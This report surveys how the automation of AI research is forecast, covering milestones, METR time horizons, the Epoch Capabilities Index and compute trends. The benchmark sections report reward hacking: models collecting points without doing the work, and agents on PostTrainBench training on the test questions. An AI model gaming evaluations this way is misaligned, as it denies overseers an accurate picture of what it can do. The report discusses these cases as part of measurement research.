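# Forecasting the automation of AI research: how the forecasts are justified and how they guide data-centre investment

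## How AI research is done and what automating it would mean

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Most frontier AI R&D happens inside a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their main product is the large language model, a program that learns by predicting what comes next in a vast body of text and can then answer questions, write software and operate a computer. For most of the field's history, people did all the R&D themselves, but they now hand a growing share of it to models they built earlier. AI R&D automation is this transfer of work from people to AI systems. Forecasting it means estimating how far it will go, how soon, and how much faster AI will improve as a result.

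The idea that AI could speed up its own development dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a July 2025 workshop on the subject held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes differing views of the tools that AI companies now use daily. Some observers think the tools look like the early stages of such an explosion, while others think they look about as momentous as the move from machine code to modern programming languages. A company that holds the first view has reason to build far more data centres than one that holds the second.

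### From an idea to a finished model

One example of AI research is improving the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers after each batch of training data. A better optimizer brings the model to the same quality with less computation. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* puts the gain from Muon, a recent optimizer, at about a factor of two, and lists a variant that trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (pieces of words) without a sudden jump in error. Getting an idea like that into a finished model takes many kinds of work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, sorts this work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

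Somebody first has to decide whether to spend this quarter's people and chips on optimizers or on cleaner data. A researcher then designs the new optimizer and the experiment that will test it: which existing optimizer to compare it with, at which model sizes, on which measures. Engineers write the code, which has to work across thousands of chips at once. The team runs a series of small trainings and monitors them, because chips fail and trainings go wrong halfway. The researchers have to analyze the results carefully, because an optimizer that wins on a small model may lose its edge on a large one, and a badly tuned rival can make a mediocre idea look good. They report their findings to the colleagues in charge of the company's main models, who decide whether to try the idea at a larger scale, where the cycle repeats at greater cost. The few ideas that survive are used in the core training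 run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much the same process from the inside and adds that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks under the six phases. The "Run" phase, for instance, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping finished models available to users. Each task has a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction, and at 4 it completes most of the task while a person supervises and approves. Epoch AI took inspiration from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation. O\*NET's entry for computer scientists is too coarse for this purpose, because it lists tasks such as "Analyze problems to develop solutions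 involving computer hardware and software".

Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. A deeper limitation is that the list describes how people do research. AI systems may have no use for a memo that summarizes key takeaways, and they may make progress in ways very different from those of a human laboratory. Still, the list shows which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers and which it does not.

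The phases take very different amounts of time. Eight AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 said that hypotheses were quick to form and slow to implement, though both steps were crucial. This helps to explain why coding tools changed the work first. It also explains a pattern in figures from OpenAI, which used Epoch AI's list to sort the output of its coding agents (models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools). In January 2026, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were also producing much more technical help and monitoring of runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output.

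### Reasoning models, compute and algorithmic progress

The agents that do such work run on reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Developers start with an ordinary language model, have it write many attempts at each problem, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that the steps behind the good scores become more likely. The method suits verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check easily and automatically, such as writing a proof or a program with tests. Choosing which experiment to run next has no such automatic check. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists a published recipe with four stages: training on a few worked examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, training on the resulting model's best answers, and reinforcement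 learning on requests of all kinds. The gain from reasoning training was large, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis that found it comparable, on at least some benchmarks, to the gain from the Transformer, the network design on which today's language models rest.

AI development uses computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute is used to train the main models. Experiment compute is used to try out research ideas, for example in small runs that test a new optimizer. Inference compute runs finished models, for customers and for the agents that assist researchers.

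Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final training runs of released models. They put the share at 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclose their total R&D compute spending. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and unreleased models. (Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.) A company with thousands of automated researchers would therefore still have to ration the chips they use to test their ideas. No public data show how much of their research budgets companies already spend on inference.

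AI research produces algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching the predictive accuracy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, took 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019, a gain of roughly 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates collected in the paper range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all methods together. Forecasts of how much AI might speed up algorithmic progress therefore start from a disputed figure for its present speed.

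Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute this year and 400 next year, and in the meantime its researchers find methods that need a third as much compute for any given result. The 400 units can then do what 1,200 would have done before, so effective compute has grown twelvefold (4 × 3). If AI doubled the pace of research while the company's compute still grew fourfold, the year would contain two years' worth of algorithmic progress, a ninefold gain (3 × 3), and effective compute would grow 36-fold.

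The example generously assumes that research can double its pace with no extra compute for experiments, whereas algorithmic progress has so far come with ever more compute. Effective compute is also an imperfect measure, because the gain can depend on which measure of capability defines "the same result". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that builds its main model around effective compute, now considers the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

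### Fixing the question

When AI will automate AI research depends on what counts as automating it. The milestones in use range roughly from weaker to stronger.

| Milestone | What has to be true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern (OpenAI) | AI carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | How much steering the AI needs |
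| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | AI can do all the coding at a leading AI company in place of its human coders | Who chooses the experiments |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI, goal for March 2028) | AI advances the field under human supervision | How much people still decide |
| R&D automatability (Cunningham and colleagues) | AI on its own makes improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Whether companies replace their researchers, and whether progress speeds up |
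| Self-sustaining acceleration (Cunningham and colleagues) | Progress keeps speeding up though human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed | How fast it gets and how long it lasts |
| Intelligence explosion | AI-driven acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less | How soon the effects reach the world outside AI companies |

OpenAI's chief executive announced the company's two goals in October 2025: an intern-level assistant for September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" for 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). By its own measurements, OpenAI has reached the first goal. Descriptions of the second differ. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend). Harvey describes one that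 handles entire research projects, and Fortune (2026) describes one that could set its own research questions. A system could carry out whole projects very well without ever choosing a worthwhile question, so a bet on March 2028 needs to specify which description applies.

The Automated Coder has a sharper definition, though it too has shifted. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) requires AI systems, using 5% of a company's compute, to be as productive at coding on their own as the company's human coders would be without AI. The group's 2026 update defines the milestone more plainly, as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. No company is likely to test this, so forecasters must infer the answer from indirect evidence. The Automated Coder also differs from the "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*,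 published in 2025 by the same circle of forecasters. The superhuman coder had to work at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. Comparing a forecast made in 2025 for one milestone with a forecast made in 2026 for the other, as if they were the same, can therefore suggest that the forecasters changed their minds when they may not have.

R&D automatability concerns what AI could do, regardless of how companies use it. Slow adoption or regulation might keep human researchers in their jobs long after AI could match them, so the size of a company's research staff is a poor measure of automatability. Even AI that can do research alone could vary widely in ability. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra distinguishes three levels. At adequacy, AI could just barely keep a field going without people. At parity, losing the AIs would slow progress more than losing the people. At supremacy, removing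 the people would raise output. Adequacy could come years before supremacy.

The table's ranking does not hold at its strong end. Cunningham and colleagues show why full automation might not set off the intelligence explosion that Good took for granted: good ideas may become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them, or a shortage of compute or data may stall the process. Acceleration could also begin before full automation, if the feedback is strong enough while people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues also define an intelligence explosion far more strictly than the table does, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which can happen in equations but not in a real laboratory.

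The date of one milestone is therefore a poor guide to the date of another. Suppose a team needs ten weeks to take an idea from proposal to verdict: five to write and debug the code, three to wait for experiments on the available chips, and two to choose the idea and interpret the results. If an Automated Coder cuts the coding time to almost nothing, the cycle takes about five weeks. Research then goes about twice as fast, which is the most that faster coding alone can achieve, and people still choose the experiments. When they stop doing so depends on how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions and learn the right lessons from results. The AI Futures Project assumes that the two skills tend to advance together, so an early date for coding is some evidence of an early date for taste. The evidence is weak, though. In some of the group's simulations, getting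 from a fully automated researcher to superintelligence takes months, while in others progress fizzles out until more compute arrives.

The situation in the example is close to the present one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May, while people still chose the problems. Human review of that code then became a bottleneck. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law, in which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Favaro and Clark still expect compounding acceleration even if Claude never acquires good taste. They argue that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that a person who only sets directions can direct far more work than one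 who also carries it out. This argument is persuasive for the weeks of coding in the example, but less so for the weeks of waiting for chips.

Toner and colleagues found that the workshop's participants often talked past one another because they pictured this process differently. One view is that each gain in automation helps bring about the next, and bottlenecks are overcome as they appear. Another is that the same loop runs, but each round yields less and capabilities level off early. Those who think in terms of Amdahl's law expect some tasks to be hard to automate and to limit progress to a pace people can manage. The "expanding pie" view is that progress may be very fast but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do. Someone who holds this last view can accept every published figure on automated coding and still expect human researchers to remain central.

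All the dates in the AI Futures Project's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. An investor who treats them as unconditional will expect automation too early if anyone slows development.

### The trouble with "recursive self-improvement"

Much of the public discussion instead uses the term recursive self-improvement (RSI). *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects what writers since Good have meant by it and by related terms. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied it to a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. In 2014, Nick Bostrom described an AI that designs an improved version of itself, in a process that might continue long enough to cause an intelligence explosion. In 2026, Tom Davidson and co-authors included the explosion in their description. Clark,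 a co-founder of Anthropic, has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system can design its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI labs compounds.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, finds that people who use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) agree only that it involves models' capabilities feeding back into the improvement of models. Some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback that produces faster-than-exponential growth, and Favaro and Clark reserve it for a fully autonomous process.

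The probability of "RSI by the end of 2028" depends on what counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). It is 100% if any feedback counts, since AI tools already help to build AI. If only a fully autonomous successor counts, the probability is a matter of judgement, and Clark puts it at a little over 60%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) printed that estimate in the same article in which it used "recursive self-improvement" for AI that merely helps to speed up AI research. A month later Anthropic, using the strict sense, wrote that "we are not there yet". Readers of both could easily conclude that Anthropic had changed its mind.

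The loose use of "RSI" also matters for policy. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track their progress toward RSI publicly, but its post uses the terms "rapid RSI" and "full RSI" without defining either. Those definitions would almost entirely determine what a company had to disclose. Cunningham and colleagues use the term in their paper's title, but their technical argument is about self-sustaining acceleration instead, which has the advantage that researchers can state a condition for it and look for data.

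### What a forecast can rest on

The most common way to forecast the automation of AI research is to extend a trend. The trend may be in an input, such as effective compute, or in a result, such as METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete. Epoch AI regards both as proxies. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to match a top researcher, so any threshold on a compute chart is a guess. Time-horizon tests omit much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success. Forecasters risk extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI R&D in levels, from engineering through conducting experiments and ideation to strategy and leadership. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Data on those levels may stay scarce until shortly before full automation.

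A trend line also leaves out the effect of AI speeding up the research that produces the trend. Models of feedback include it, using equations for how capability affects research and how research affects capability. Their weakness is that their inputs are uncertain, and METR considers the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. A model's structure also limits the questions it can be used to answer. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and research taste as a single skill, so it presents its model as a way to date milestones, not to predict the speed of what comes after them.

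AI companies' internal measurements track the automation of AI research most directly. They include the share of code that AI writes, the number of experiments each researcher runs, and how often agents succeed at the tasks people give them. Only the companies have this data, and they choose what to publish. Usage figures also lag behind capability, as Toner and colleagues point out, because a model can do a task before anyone relies on it. OpenAI concedes that easily gathered indicators, such as the amount of code, have an uncertain relation to research progress.

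Forecasters use expert judgement to fill the gaps left by other methods, and also within those methods, to choose the trend and guess parameters nobody has measured. The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe showed the limits of this judgement. Participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or a slower climb to an early plateau, and each group could reconcile evidence that seemed to favour the other with its own view. For example, the AI models of the time were poor at operating a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed the software around the models, which they thought better tools would soon fix.

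## Extrapolating benchmark results

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To extrapolate from one, a forecaster plots the scores of successive models against their release dates, fits a line, and reads off when the line will reach a chosen level. Most scores are hard to use this way. On a coding test, for example, nobody knows what percentage an automated researcher would get, and the scale stops at 100%. METR's time horizon avoids both problems because it expresses ability as a length of time, which has no upper limit and is how people describe the size of a research project.

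### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person anywhere from seconds to more than a day. To time a task, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable human times. The professionals start with no background knowledge of the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Someone who already knew the code would probably be quicker.

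A model then attempts each task six times. METR's staff look for reward hacking, in which a model collects the points without doing the work, and rescore those attempts. Finally they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the probability of success at any task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of success on a task of length t is

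p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where a larger b means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer.

In spring 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, according to a METR risk report that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarizes. Three halvings separate 12 hours from 1.5, and the odds of success rise from 1:1 to 4:1 over that range, so b is about two-thirds and each halving of task length multiplies the odds by about 1.6. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, such a model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 45 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. Even so, the curve is shallow enough to matter to anyone who plans to leave an AI researcher unattended.

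The time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can do, though people often take it for the length of time the AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon means an average success rate of about 50% on two-hour tasks, but the rate varies from task to task. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

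### How fast the horizon has grown

The original paper found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the same doubling time for the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at 3.5 months. At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold with a seven-month doubling time.

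Some of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. With the old task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered METR's time-horizon estimate for one early version of GPT-4 by more than half and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, and both changes make the trend line steeper.

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and found, using results from 26 models, that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though METR's chart shows both as tenfold growth. GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet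 had one of an hour in early 2025, so models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range during the years when the trend appeared to speed up.

The easy stretch cannot be the whole explanation, though, because METR's estimates also rose quickly beyond the 30-minute mark. They went from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

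METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

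Forecasters disagree about whether time horizons will keep growing exponentially. METR compared several shapes on the data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a linear or a hyperbolic trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports a common argument that growth will be faster than exponential, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader of the post replied that, in human careers, becoming good at tasks of a few weeks does not make a junior programmer ready to guide a project of a million lines. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a slowdown to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, because companies cannot go on increasing the compute for reasoning training as fast as they have.

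### How far 16 hours is from a month

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced the following month. It estimated a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The waiting time from there to any longer horizon is

months = D × log₂(T / H)

where D is the doubling time in months, T the target length and H the present horizon. A working month has about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. At 3.5 months each, the doublings take about 12 months, until March 2027. At seven months each they take about 24, until March 2028.

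The table repeats the calculation for a project of three working months (501 hours) and for other starting points. For 80% reliability, the calculation starts from 3.5 hours, the midpoint of the range of 3 to 4 hours that METR considered likely for the companies' best internal models that spring.

| Starting horizon, March 2026 | One month of work, doubling every 3.5 months | One month of work, doubling every 7 months | Three months of work, doubling every 3.5 months | Three months of work, doubling every 7 months |
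|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 hours (top of interval) | 6 months | 11 months | 11 months | 22 months |
| 16 hours (METR's estimate) | 12 months | 24 months | 17 months | 35 months |
| 8.5 hours (bottom of interval) | 15 months | 30 months | 21 months | 41 months |
| 3.5 hours (80% reliability) | 20 months | 39 months | 25 months | 50 months |

Requiring three months of work instead of one adds about five months to the 12-month figure, and requiring 80% reliability adds about eight. Using either end of METR's interval changes the date by at most six months. The slower doubling time adds 12 months, more than any other single choice, and also doubles the effect of all the others. This is because the doubling time scales the whole wait in the formula, while an error in the starting point or the target only adds or removes a few doublings.

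For the same reason, the trend is more useful than any single estimate on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could shift every model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, but that would move the forecast date by only about four months at the faster pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. These results are reassuring about METR's handling of human times, but they do not settle which years to fit the line to, a choice that changes the doubling time by a factor of two.

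*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI R&D projects by mid-2028. In the table, AI reaches three months of work at 80% reliability in April 2028 if the horizon doubles every 3.5 months, and one month of work at 50% reliability in March 2028 if it doubles every seven months. Forecasters can therefore agree on a date but disagree widely about the pace of progress and what counts as success.

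The 80% dates also assume that the two horizons grow at the same rate. METR has found that their trends are very similar. But in the paper's first version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, and in the spring 2026 figures it is an eighth as long. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% line seemed to return to slower growth after OpenAI's o3 model of April 2025, while the 50% line kept climbing. Some suspected that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates. If the gap is really widening, reliable automation will come later than the bottom row suggests.

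### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon is based on one organization's tasks, whereas Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks, 37 by Todd's count, into a single score. The method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability rating, and each benchmark a difficulty rating and a number for how steeply scores rise with capability. The expected score is a logistic function of capability minus difficulty, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together to match the known scores as closely as possible. An old model tested only on easy benchmarks can be placed on the same scale as a new one tested only on hard benchmarks, because models released between them were tested on both.

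This makes the ECI hard to saturate, since Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. But a score has no meaning on its own, because Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning scores to reference models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130). Nobody knows what score an automated researcher would have. The index is therefore better for detecting changes in the pace of progress than for predicting when AI will reach a particular milestone.

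Since early 2024 the ECI has grown about twice as fast as before, which matches the trend in the time horizon. The two measures are not fully independent, however. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none in WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems without external tools. Only about a year of data on that test predates reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed an acceleration. Even so, the evidence for acceleration comes mainly from the subjects that companies have focused on most in training their models.

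Forecasters sometimes convert one measure into the other, which can give wrong results. When Mythos Preview appeared, it was far above the earlier trend on Anthropic's own version of the index. Todd inferred a 50% horizon of around 40 hours and an 80% horizon of around six. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* put the 50% horizon at 87 hours and calculated that if it then doubled every month, AI would complete tasks several years long by the end of 2026. The author thought this unlikely and suspected that the model was an outlier. METR's interval includes 40 hours but not 87, and its figure for the 80% horizon of internal models, 3 to 4 hours, is well below Todd's six.

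### Benchmarks of AI research

Other benchmarks test AI agents directly on research tasks. RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024 and later included in its time-horizon tasks, has seven research-engineering problems. Given two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. But the experts improved more with extra time, scoring slightly higher than the agents at eight hours and twice as high at 32 hours. OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent scored 21% when the benchmark came out. Doctoral-level researchers scored 41% on a smaller set of papers after 48 hours of work.

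PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours and one high-end chip to turn a raw language model into one that follows instructions and solves problems. In early 2026 the best agent's models averaged 23% across the tests, compared with 51% for the versions the models' developers had released. Some agents cheated, for instance by training on the test questions. The models behind all these scores are now old, but the comparisons still show that people beat the agents on RE-Bench and PaperBench by working for long stretches.

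Newer models have handled longer tasks. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI R&D tasks that would each take a human expert more than 40 hours. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

The research firm SemiAnalysis released the GDPx benchmark in November 2026. Its 206 tasks come from eleven fields in which the firm expects frontier AI to matter most, including "recursive self-improvement". In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. An overall score can evidently hide a weakness in the skill that has driven the automation of research so far.

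METR's November update includes a task that relies more on research judgement, in which models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers grade their designs. Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models reach "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. However, Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

### From passing a test to doing research

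The most immediate difficulty is that the tests have too few long tasks to measure the best models well. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks in January 2026 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR (2026) described even this enlarged set as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A horizon of 16 hours in March would have reached about 39 hours by December if it doubled every seven months, or 95 hours on the faster trend, and METR could not distinguish these outcomes with the old tasks. Reward hacking adds to the uncertainty. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes.

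METR's defenders reply that researchers can measure strong models in other ways. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* lists several, including AI judges trained to estimate how hard a task is, and observation of real use. Its author accepts the drawback that many of these measures would not be in human hours. METR might be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive without knowing whether the AI's horizon exceeds 200 hours. Some of the errors also make the models' horizons too low. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

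A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are unusually tidy: they are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be checked by a program. METR's original study found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and follow-up work found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. The same happens on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which models fix real problems in open-source software and their code is judged by automated tests. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing changes written by agents that were recent at the time. METR points out that human programmers revise their work after review, and that the agents might have fixed many of the rejected changes with the same feedback or better prompting. That is a fair reply about what AI could achieve, but such feedback takes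 a reviewer's time, and a fully automated laboratory would have no human reviewers.

Defenders also point out that AI can have shorter time horizons in one field than in another and still improve as quickly. METR (2026) found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, but it has seen similar exponential growth across fields. If the gap stays constant, computer use trails software by 5 to 7 doublings, or roughly 19 to 23 months at the faster pace. If research as a whole trails METR's tasks by a constant factor, forecasters can add the corresponding delay to their predicted dates.

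Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is large and growing. Naam compares the 80% horizons that benchmarks imply with those implied by AI's success on work inside OpenAI and Google. The internal horizons are only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, and the benchmark horizons for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. At the faster pace, a constant 33-fold gap would delay the dates in the table's bottom row by about 18 months. But OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, and if that continues, the delay will keep growing.

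The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is converted from the ECI, and the conversion may be too generous, as Todd's figure for Mythos Preview was. Even a twofold error would leave most of the gap. Impossible tasks are a more serious complication. If one in four of the longer tasks that employees hand over is impossible with the information supplied, even a perfect agent will succeed on only 75% of them, and its 80% horizon will look very short. The comparison also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which might be ahead. These problems don't eliminate the discrepancy. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from Epoch AI, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

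Epoch AI's criticism of "streetlighting", extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure, applies to benchmarks in general. If the skills that are hard to test improve more slowly, forecasters will not discover this by measuring the easily tested ones better. Part of the defence of extrapolation is its record, and Epoch AI itself concedes that drawing a line and extending it works well enough to be state of the art. METR's new judgement tasks address the criticism more directly, and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist often sceptical of claims about AI, welcomed them. So far, however, the tasks yield grades such as "borderline above the bar", from which forecasters cannot calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

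## Extrapolating the growth of computing power

Growth in effective compute may explain why time horizons are growing. AI systems have become more capable as effective compute has grown, and that growth has been exponential because companies keep adding chips and researchers keep finding methods that need less computation. If this is the cause, capability should keep rising at roughly its present pace while compute keeps growing, and slow when compute growth slows. A line fitted to time horizons gives forecasters no way to tell when the growth might end, because it does not explain why they grow.

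There is good evidence linking compute to capability. Cunningham and colleagues note that the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. At the slope they use, ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points. For comparison, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

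### How fast compute is growing

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. This growth comes from training costs, which rise about 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar, which rises about 1.5-fold a year.

The figure is less certain for the last two years, because Epoch AI has little data on the training of closed models after early 2025. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ operations. Companies' total compute is better documented. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster than its electrical power because chips also became more efficient. Epoch AI's *Introducing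 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in those two years, or about fourfold a year. About half of it went to R&D in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024, so the compute for research grew more slowly than the total.

The world's supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly than the leading companies' use of it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

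### How much better methods add

Estimates of algorithmic progress are far less certain. The usual reference, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, puts it at threefold a year for the first stage of training, with a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches a similar figure from the price of running a model at a given level of performance, which has fallen five- to tenfold a year. After the paper isolates open models, to control for competition, and divides by the fall in hardware prices, about threefold remains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares both figures with a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its author notes that the three agree closely, but questions what they measure.

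In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now guesses a higher rate of tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, because earlier estimates mostly miss the gains from reasoning training. Ho also concedes a weakness in the 2024 paper, which assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given date. MIT economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

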